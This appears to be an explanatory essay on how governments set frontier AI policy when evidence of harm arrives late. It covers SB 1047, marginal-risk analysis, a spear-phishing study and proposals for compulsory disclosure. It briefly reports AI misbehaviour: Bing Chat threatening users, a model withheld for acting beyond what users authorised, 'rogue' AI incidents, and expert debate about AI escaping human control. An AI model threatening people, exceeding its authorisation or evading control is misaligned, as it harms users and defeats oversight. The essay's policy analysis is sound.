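# The evidence dilemma in AI policy: deciding when evidence on frontier AI is inconclusive and late

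## What the evidence dilemma is and why evidence lags

The evidence dilemma in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for better evidence. Officials who act early may impose a measure that is ineffective or harmful, while those who wait may get the evidence too late to use it. The dilemma is sharpest for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and can write, program and reason across many subjects. These models change within months, but evidence about the harm they may do takes longer to gather.

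The United States Commerce Department faced such a choice in June 2026. Anthropic, an American developer, had just launched two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon and other companies reportedly warned the department that users could get round the safeguards and use the models for crime, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). No one could yet observe how many people would do so, or with what result. On 12 June the department barred all foreign nationals from both models. Its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Much of the analysis came afterwards. When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary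 Howard Lutnick wrote that it had spent the past two weeks analysing Fable 5 with Anthropic, according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). By then, most customers had lost nearly three weeks' use of the models. If the department had finished its analysis first and the warnings had been right, attackers would have had those weeks to use the models instead. It is hard to see how anyone could now establish whether the order prevented an attack.

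### Three statements of the dilemma

The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the first edition, Bengio (2025) wrote that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that delay might leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities leapt. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the risk of acting early more strongly, writing that it may do harm and may entrench interventions that do not work.

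The third statement, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), is that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but by the time it exists it may be too late to make them. This version omits the drawbacks of acting too early, so it leans further towards action than the earlier ones do. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further at the launch in July, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was giving his own advice, as the panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise makes no policy recommendations.

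Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition drew on 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). More than 100 experts contributed to the second. The UN panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, has 40 members serving in their personal capacities. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and several other members worked on one or both of the earlier reports. The three statements are therefore not independent findings. But the contributors agreed that the evidence comes late even though they disagree a good deal about how large the risks are.

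### Risk and uncertainty

Much of the evidence officials receive comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluator may give the model exam questions, let it attack a simulated computer network, or try to get it to produce dangerous instructions. The results describe the model, but a policymaker needs to know how likely a harm is in the real world and how bad it would be.

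Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, use this gap to distinguish risk from uncertainty. They speak of risk when we can estimate both the likelihood and severity of an event, and of uncertainty when we cannot reliably estimate at least one of them. In their cybersecurity example, we may know that a model can help with certain kinds of attack but have no estimate of how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy.

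The distinction matters because the usual method of choosing a policy needs the missing numbers. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would lower the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the measure when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

In a hypothetical example, a measure that costs $1 billion and guards against a loss of $100 billion is worth having if it cuts the probability of that loss by more than one percentage point. A motor insurer can find that probability by counting accidents, but nobody can count cases of something that has not happened. Bengio reported in 2025 that experts disagreed about whether AI systems might escape all human control within several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. Estimates this far apart can easily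 fall on both sides of the one-point threshold, so the measure would be worth having by some experts' estimates and not by others'. A Bayesian would still assign a probability, but the decision would then depend on which expert's estimate was used.

### An older problem

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described a general form of the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The information problem is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is extensively developed and widely used. The power problem is that by then the technology is entrenched, and changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge wanted people to introduce new technologies in small steps and in forms that remain easy to alter, so that they could learn from mistakes while these were still inexpensive to correct. He did not conclude that society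 should forbid new technologies.

AI fits this pattern, but it is becoming entrenched sooner than earlier technologies did. According to the United Nations panel, the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users in two months. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

Time also does less to solve the information problem for frontier AI than for most technologies. People drive cars for long enough that accident statistics accumulate, but a frontier model is replaced too soon for that. Researchers may publish a careful study of one model's effects after its users have moved to a successor with different abilities, and someone must then judge how much of the finding applies to the new model.

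For some models, the power problem begins on the day of release. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and no one can recall the copies. Collingridge's advice to proceed by reversible steps is therefore of little help with such releases. But AI is not always harder to control than older technologies. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June, which is more control than any car maker had over the cars it had sold.

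### Four groups of causes

Bengio and colleagues sort the causes of the dilemma into gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. In their account, the scientific gaps and information asymmetries create the dilemma because the evidence does not exist or does not reach the people who must decide. Market failures and weak institutions make it worse, and would hinder a sound response even if the evidence were plentiful.

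The scientific gap begins with how developers make these models. Instead of programming a model's behaviour line by line, they train a neural network on vast amounts of text until it predicts the next word well, then train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The training objective captures only part of what developers want, and the safety training may not extend to unfamiliar inputs. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in a language that is rare in its training data, so officials can infer little about other languages from a clean result in English. This is one source of the evaluation gap, the difference between test results and how a system performs or does harm in real use. Researchers also often cannot trace which of a model's billions of parameters produced a given answer, so they cannot offer the quantified assurances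 that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must provide.

Other evidence exists but stays inside companies. Developers know what data they trained a model on but usually do not disclose it, partly to protect trade secrets and partly for security. Experiments have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so outsiders who knew what the data contained could better judge what the model might know. Outsiders also cannot simply repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

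Markets weaken the incentive to look for evidence. A developer that delays a release for another month of testing loses customers to less cautious rivals, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a woman without her consent, she is harmed even though she had no part in the sale. Firms therefore tend to do less testing than society would want, though they can resist this pressure. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay well enough within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

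Public institutions could in principle make up the shortfall by testing models themselves. The American centre responsible for this receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Countries would also have to coordinate, because a model built under one country's rules may cause harm in another, and money alone would not remove that difficulty.

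### Months against years

Another part of the institutional cause is that AI companies release models faster than governments can legislate. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI had set the general release of its GPT-5.6 models for 9 July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a little over four months later, having discarded GPT-6.1 in between. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

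A rough calculation shows how far AI can outpace legislation. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would double five to nine times in the three years from a law's first draft to its enforcement. The law would then apply to systems that handle tasks roughly 35 to 500 times as long as those systems could handle when it was drafted. The trend may not last, but legislators can hardly count on it stopping.

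What rules measure can also go out of date. Some current schemes decide which models need closer management by how much computation was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold on training computation doesn't measure. Even scientific reviews can be out of date by the time they are published. The first *International AI Safety Report* was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished.

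A government's executive branch can act much faster than its legislature. The June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to comply at once. In the same month, President Trump issued an executive order under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) considers such review reasonable in principle but objects that the process ran for its first eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines. Officials who don't have to publish their criteria can decide quickly, but they leave others with little basis for judging whether the evidence justified the decision.

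### What evidence is missing

People who complain of missing evidence may mean evidence about what a model can do, what people will do with it, or whether a safeguard or policy works.

Evidence about capability usually comes first, because evaluators can test a model before its release, but it is not always conclusive. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

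Evidence about how an AI model is used accumulates mainly after release, and depends on much besides the model. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. The number of extra break-ins this ability leads to depends on how many attackers want to use it and how quickly defenders use the same tool to repair their systems. Effects on the labor market are also hard to predict from the model alone. The United Nations panel cites a relative decline in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel interprets the difference as a sign that institutions shape the outcome. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, so the two findings may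 not be comparable. Either way, no test of the model itself could have predicted both results.

Evidence about safeguards and policies is the hardest to obtain because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. If no attack follows a new safeguard, the safeguard may have stopped one, or nobody may have tried. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world, which they attribute partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Nobody can observe a policy's effects until someone adopts it, so a government that demands field evidence for a new policy before adopting it will never adopt it. Pilot schemes, laboratory tests of safeguards and experience from other industries can fill part of the gap, but policymakers must still judge how far the results transfer.

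### Five answers

Five answers to the dilemma recur in the policy debate. Some hold that governments should impose no binding limits until there is strong evidence of harm, because early rules are costly and may be misdirected. Others would begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to test models, document them and report incidents. Advocates of if-then commitments would specify in advance which measures take effect once a model reaches a given level of capability or risk. A more precautionary school would require developers to show that a model is acceptably safe before they release it. Others focus on societal resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, and would build defences that are worth having whichever forecast is right.

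## The case for waiting: no binding limits without strong evidence

People can think AI may be dangerous and still want to wait for strong evidence before limiting it. If the chance of some catastrophe is 10%, a rule aimed at the wrong models, or at a step that attackers can skip, leaves the chance at 10% and still costs money to follow and enforce. Legislators therefore need to know enough about how a harm would happen to believe that their measure would prevent it, and they often don't know enough about harms that have never happened.

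Meanwhile, the burdens of binding limits start at once. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many sales, but a small one cannot. Users also lose out if developers withhold their products. For example, Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter that Meta had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

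Supporters of waiting also point out that much of the misuse people fear, such as using a chatbot to commit fraud, is already illegal. An industry coalition argued in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that legislators could deal with any misuse of AI through laws that hold "bad actors directly responsible". Such laws work less well when the police cannot reach the culprit, when an AI system does damage that nobody intended, or when the harm is so large that a later prosecution does little to make up for it.

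### Marginal risk

Whether existing law and defences are enough depends on what AI changes. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made the idea prominent in AI policy. The paper is about open-weight models, but the same comparison with existing tools works for any model.

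An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then measures how much harm people already do with existing tools and how well existing defences limit it. The analyst needs these baselines to measure what AI adds and check whether those defences cover it. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how easily defenders could adapt, and want analysts to state their assumptions.

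The method does not always show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them, sometimes on a phone, and good defences were hard to find.

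They found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete, but added that this did not make the studies wrong. A study that leaves out existing defences cannot show either that AI increases the risk or that the risk is low. The method also cannot assess dangers that nobody has thought of, since an analyst has to name a threat before measuring it.

### Phishing as a worked example

Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people reveal a password or open a harmful link. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. Suppose the threat is a criminal of ordinary skill who wants office workers to click a link.

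*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a test on 101 participants divided into four groups. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received emails written by human experts. The researchers' AI tool, which looked up each target and wrote the email without help, also got 54% to click, and 56% when a person assisted it.

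How much the AI added depends on what the criminal would have done without it. It added nothing for a criminal who could have hired an expert, but 42 percentage points for one who would have sent generic emails. The groups averaged only about 25 people, so the tie between AI and experts is approximate.

Then come the defences. Email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and in the same study a language model detected well over 90% of the phishing emails with few false alarms. Take a hypothetical filter that stops 90% of all phishing, and a criminal who sends 1,000 emails:

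| Emails sent | Clicks without the filter | Clicks with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generic | 120 | 12 |
| 1,000 written by AI | 540 | 54 |
| 10,000 written by AI | 5,400 | 540 |

The filter cuts AI's advantage from 420 clicks to 42. But if AI makes tailored emails so cheap that the criminal sends ten times as many, 540 people click despite the filter. An experiment that compares single emails can't detect the effect of this extra volume. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore treats the volume of attacks separately from how convincing, well targeted or automated they are.

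Newer studies have not even settled how convincing the emails are. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing samples. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes the findings on persuasiveness as mixed, and warns that making a message cheaper to write does not make it more convincing. That study asked people what they would do with an email but did not observe what they actually did. None of these experiments measured how much more money criminals took by using AI, which is what a legislator would most like to know. Phishing is also an easy case to study, because researchers can safely test it on volunteers.

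### California's SB 1047

The argument for waiting had its best-known success in California in 2024. That August, the legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI catastrophes. It applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.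 Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. For violations that did harm or put the public in imminent danger, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million and $30 million.

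The bill included its own marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Lofgren objected that nobody could yet apply such tests reliably. She told Wiener that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a model might cause a critical harm, and that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. For the second point she cited Kapoor and colleagues. Their paper supports the claim that evidence was scarce, but for most of the threats they surveyed, they found too little research to characterise the risk, which is different from finding it small.

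Lofgren also feared for small companies. The bill did not cover most of them directly, but many build on models that larger firms give away, and she expected those firms to stop doing so if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, made the same complaint to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). He compared the bill to banning the production of raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Lofgren's related objection, that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off, is weaker against the bill as passed, because the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not those that others had downloaded. Customers of a model that runs on its developer's computers can lose access with or without a law, as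 Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026.

The legislature amended the bill in August, but Lofgren and another California Democrat, Anna Eshoo, still opposed it, citing "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker would need. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements, so their demand for evidence applied only to its restrictions.

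Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", although people often cite the veto as a victory for waiting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That last point was a forecast about harm that had not happened, and he offered no evidence for it. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

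### How strong the evidence must be

Five days before the veto, 17 academics proposed a general standard in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that "if policymakers pursue highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", and warned that major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. Seven of the 17 had also worked on the marginal-risk paper, and the group recommended that researchers study every major risk in the same way.

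They defined neither "highly committal" nor "high", though much depends on both. A ban on releasing a model is surely a commitment, but it is less clear whether a duty to report incidents is one. The rest of the article suggests that they would set a lower bar for such duties, as they favoured more transparency, reporting of harm after release, and possibly a registry of capable models. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) liken some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's, and point out that five of the article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose.

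The group later put more weight on producing evidence, which is quite different from waiting for it. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), its article in *Science*, treats expert disagreement about a risk as a reason for policymakers to speed up research. Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that the aim was to avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

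Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes a more straightforward case for waiting. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he wrote that "we should only depart from the existing regulatory regime" once we understand AI's marginal risks. He noted that many people had called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also had not seen a meaningful example of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) swaying the 2024 presidential election. These examples show that alarming forecasts can fail, but they are weaker evidence about models that can do things GPT-2 could not.

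Casado also uses "marginal risk" more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues, who include any additional risk, even an increase in an existing one. He means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did. If AI made ordinary phishing ten times as common and filters failed to keep up, Kapoor and colleagues would count a large marginal risk, while Casado might count none.

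### Probabilities without data

Some advocates of early limits argue that even a small chance of human extinction would justify great caution. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor respond that nobody has a sound way to estimate that chance.

Forecasters usually work from past cases, but no past case is much like extinction caused by AI. They can sometimes use a reliable theory instead. Astronomers, for example, can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones because the physics is the same. No such theory covers technical progress and the behaviour of governments, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at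 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best track record is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million questions before the better one is 95% likely to score higher on a standard measure. The flaw affects only about one question in a hundred, and luck on the others has a much larger effect on the scores.

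This example proves less than it seems to. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if all of them concerned events with a probability below 1%. But nobody has 1,000 questions that resemble extinction by AI, so the argument from the lack of comparable cases still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor add the political argument that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

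The obvious reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still chooses a policy. In the earlier example, a measure costs $1 billion and guards against a loss of $100 billion. A government that rejects it acts as if the measure would lower the probability of the loss by less than one percentage point. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes a similar point in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She also defends forecasts of events with few precedents. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have more precedents than extinction, so this success only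 partly supports forecasts of extinction risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their probability estimates, while opponents need not offer their own. They still want governments to act, and recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

That is a reasonable view of who should have to justify their position, but it doesn't show that mistakenly holding back does less harm than mistakenly imposing limits. Their rule excludes any policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is high, and whether that is wise depends on how high the risk is. Their claim that restrictions would make matters worse is also a forecast, and it needs the same support they ask of others.

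### What would change their minds

Most of these writers say what kind of evidence would change their minds, but not how much they would need. Casado would require a "material change in marginal risk". After the veto, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework should rest on "empirical data". Bommasani and colleagues came closest to a test by proposing a blueprint that would match particular capabilities or demonstrated harms with policy responses, but they left the matching for later.

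Narayanan and Kapoor call their objection empirical and accept that better forecasts could in theory overcome it. They discuss a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "parity" between humans and machines before 2040. If they expected human-level AI that confidently, they write, they would support making a safe transition to it a global priority. But the forecast defined parity by graduate exams, and although they agreed with it on that definition, they thought the definition too weak to mean much for policy. They want evidence of what AI does in real jobs, so better exam results would not have changed their minds.

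In October 2026, Bloomberg's editors reviewed the year in an editorial that also appeared in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. They acknowledged that recent incidents with "rogue" AI systems were unsettling, but wrote that later analyses had traced them mostly to poor oversight and engineering, which known security practices can fix. They added that hackers had used AI to apply traditional methods faster or with more sophistication. The editors concluded that such incidents so far "argue for prudence more than panic".

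They also noted that experts had reached no consensus that extinction was likely. This is weak reassurance, since there was no consensus that it was unlikely either. A fixable flaw also remains dangerous until companies fix it.

The editors nevertheless considered some binding rules prudent. They wanted Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders, and pay for government testing. In their view, the events of 2026 justified compulsory disclosure but not limits on what developers may build.

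Whether the year's hacking met the 2024 standards depends on how marginal risk is defined. Casado's standard requires a new class of risk, so faster attacks by familiar methods would not meet it. They could meet the standard of Kapoor and colleagues if defenders failed to keep pace. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the marginal risk from automated searches for security flaws was low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. If any of these assumptions has failed, people who relied on the estimate have a reason to revise it.

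## The case for rules that produce evidence first

A government can wait for evidence only if someone is gathering it. Casper and colleagues argue that much of this evidence will not be gathered unless the law requires it, because developers hold the information and have little reason to share it. They accept that a government may know too little to limit what developers build, but they think this is a reason to make developers test, document and report now.

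### Why the evidence is skewed

Companies publish the evidence that suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. The chatbot could do little direct harm, but a company would have the same reason to keep quiet about a more dangerous failure.

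Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. They can count a model's openly prejudiced statements, and developers can train a model not to make them, but the model may still associate some groups with worse qualities in ways that are harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests presented as measuring safety mostly tracked general ability, so a model could look safer just because it was more capable.

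A good record can also mislead when failures are rare. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986, and the earlier successes had made engineers less attentive to warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 39% of the time.

Industry also pays for much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some time worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

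The evidence is incomplete, but that doesn't mean the risks are larger than they look. Some biases make the risks look larger, since a safety researcher may find it easier to publish an alarming result than a dull one. Either way, more evidence from people with different interests would help.

### Rules about conduct and rules about products

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may build, release or allow, from process regulation, which governs how they work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that "the exact opposite applies" to process regulation, where limited understanding is a reason not to wait.

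Not knowing how well a rule will work can be a reason to adopt it. Suppose again that a measure costs $1 billion and guards against a loss of $100 billion, and that legislators think it equally likely to lower the probability of the loss by 3 percentage points or by 0.2 points. After its cost, the measure gains $2 billion if the higher figure is right and loses $800 million if the lower one is. The average is a gain of $600 million, so on these numbers legislators should adopt it.

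If legislators could learn from a reporting rule beforehand which figure is right, they would adopt the measure only when it was worthwhile, and the average gain would be half of $2 billion, or $1 billion. The information is therefore worth up to $400 million, and a reporting rule that costs less would pay for itself. The rule would be worth nothing if legislators already knew the answer, if the reports did not help them tell the two possibilities apart, or if the reports arrived after the loss.

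Mistakes also do less harm under process rules. A ban based on a computing threshold could keep a harmless model off the market. Casper and colleagues reply that if the same threshold only determines who must register a model, the worst result is unnecessary paperwork for some companies, a risk they call "practically negligible". That is fair for registration, but less so for some of their other proposals. An independent assessment takes time and money, and if a company may not release its model until the assessors finish, the process rule restricts the company in the meantime.

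### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues extend their comparison with the tobacco industry to the disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, they write, companies promoted doubt about the science and then cited that doubt as a reason for delay. They print three passages that are hard to tell apart and ask readers to guess the speakers, who are a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren in her letter about SB 1047.

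*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, describes how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies publicly cast doubt on dangers their own research had found. In 1954, an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming well, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

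Like these companies, AI developers are the first to learn of dangers. They test models before outsiders can, and they choose which results to publish.

The comparison is a weaker guide to motives. When cigarette makers called for more research, researchers already had strong evidence that smoking was killing people. No comparable record of deaths exists for the gravest AI risks, so people can ask for more evidence in good faith. AI companies also publish some alarming findings about their own products. In 2025, several reported that their tests could not rule out that their products could help people with biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of oil and tobacco companies.

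These examples are also a biased sample, because in all of them the people who called for delay turned out to be wrong. Someone who correctly doubts a false alarm will use much the same words, so we can't use the resemblance between Lofgren's letter and a tobacco hearing to judge whether warnings about AI are a false alarm.

The history does support compulsory disclosure, since smokers would have known more if cigarette makers had had to publish their research. It also suggests that weak disclosure rules can do harm. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and Bommasani and colleagues report that weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states.

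### Fifteen proposals and a scorecard

Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules that do not depend on which AI risk one fears most. Two would help governments see what developers are doing: a public institute that studies and tests AI, and a register of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally.

Seven would require developers to document each model's basic facts and intended behaviour, their assessment of its risks, their plan for reducing those risks, and their monitoring after release, security, computing resources, and any procedure for shutting a model down.

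Four more rules would expose this work to scrutiny through independent risk assessments, publication of redacted documents, whistleblower protections, and a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its rivals. The last two rules, on incident reports and labels for AI-generated content, would help people trace harm after it happens.

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked how many of these rules seven jurisdictions had:

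| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in full or part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Of the measures on the scorecard, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only a public institute in place. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents in the way the paper recommends. The scorecard records which rules exist, but not whether anyone obeys them or learns from them. It also counts some European duties that did not yet apply to anyone.

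### How documents change incentives

In a lawsuit, a court can usually order a company to hand over its internal documents. Unless the company has a duty to keep records, this gives it a reason not to write about danger. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a hazard creates evidence that the company knew of it, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about such emails. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal ruling about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision, as a case that Ford lost partly because of its internal documents.

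When the law requires a company to document risks, the company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing, because the missing document is itself a violation. Once the document exists, the company can't easily claim that it didn't know about the hazard, so ignoring the hazard becomes riskier for the company than fixing it. If courts can also read a rival's assessment, they can see whether the company did less than others thought necessary. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", short for a "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

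A company could still respond by writing vaguely or avoiding tests that might turn up something awkward, which is why the proposal for independent assessments matters to the rest of the scheme. The effect also depends on someone being able to sue, or on a regulator having the time and staff to read the documents.

### Former opponents converge

By the summer of 2025 the two sides of this argument had moved closer together. All 17 people who wrote the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised also signed the July 2025 article in *Science*, as did three people who had led or written the California report. The *Science* article cited tobacco and fossil fuels as industries where companies had misused calls for evidence. This time the signatories also listed their company ties.

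The article recommended that governments encourage testing before release, and that testers disclose who paid them and how much time and access they had. It said major developers should have to tell the public, as well as governments, more about their safety practices, and governments should collect reports of harm after release, as the United States does for cyber incidents. It also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, because testing a safeguard often requires tricking a model into ignoring it, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can get researchers banned or sued.

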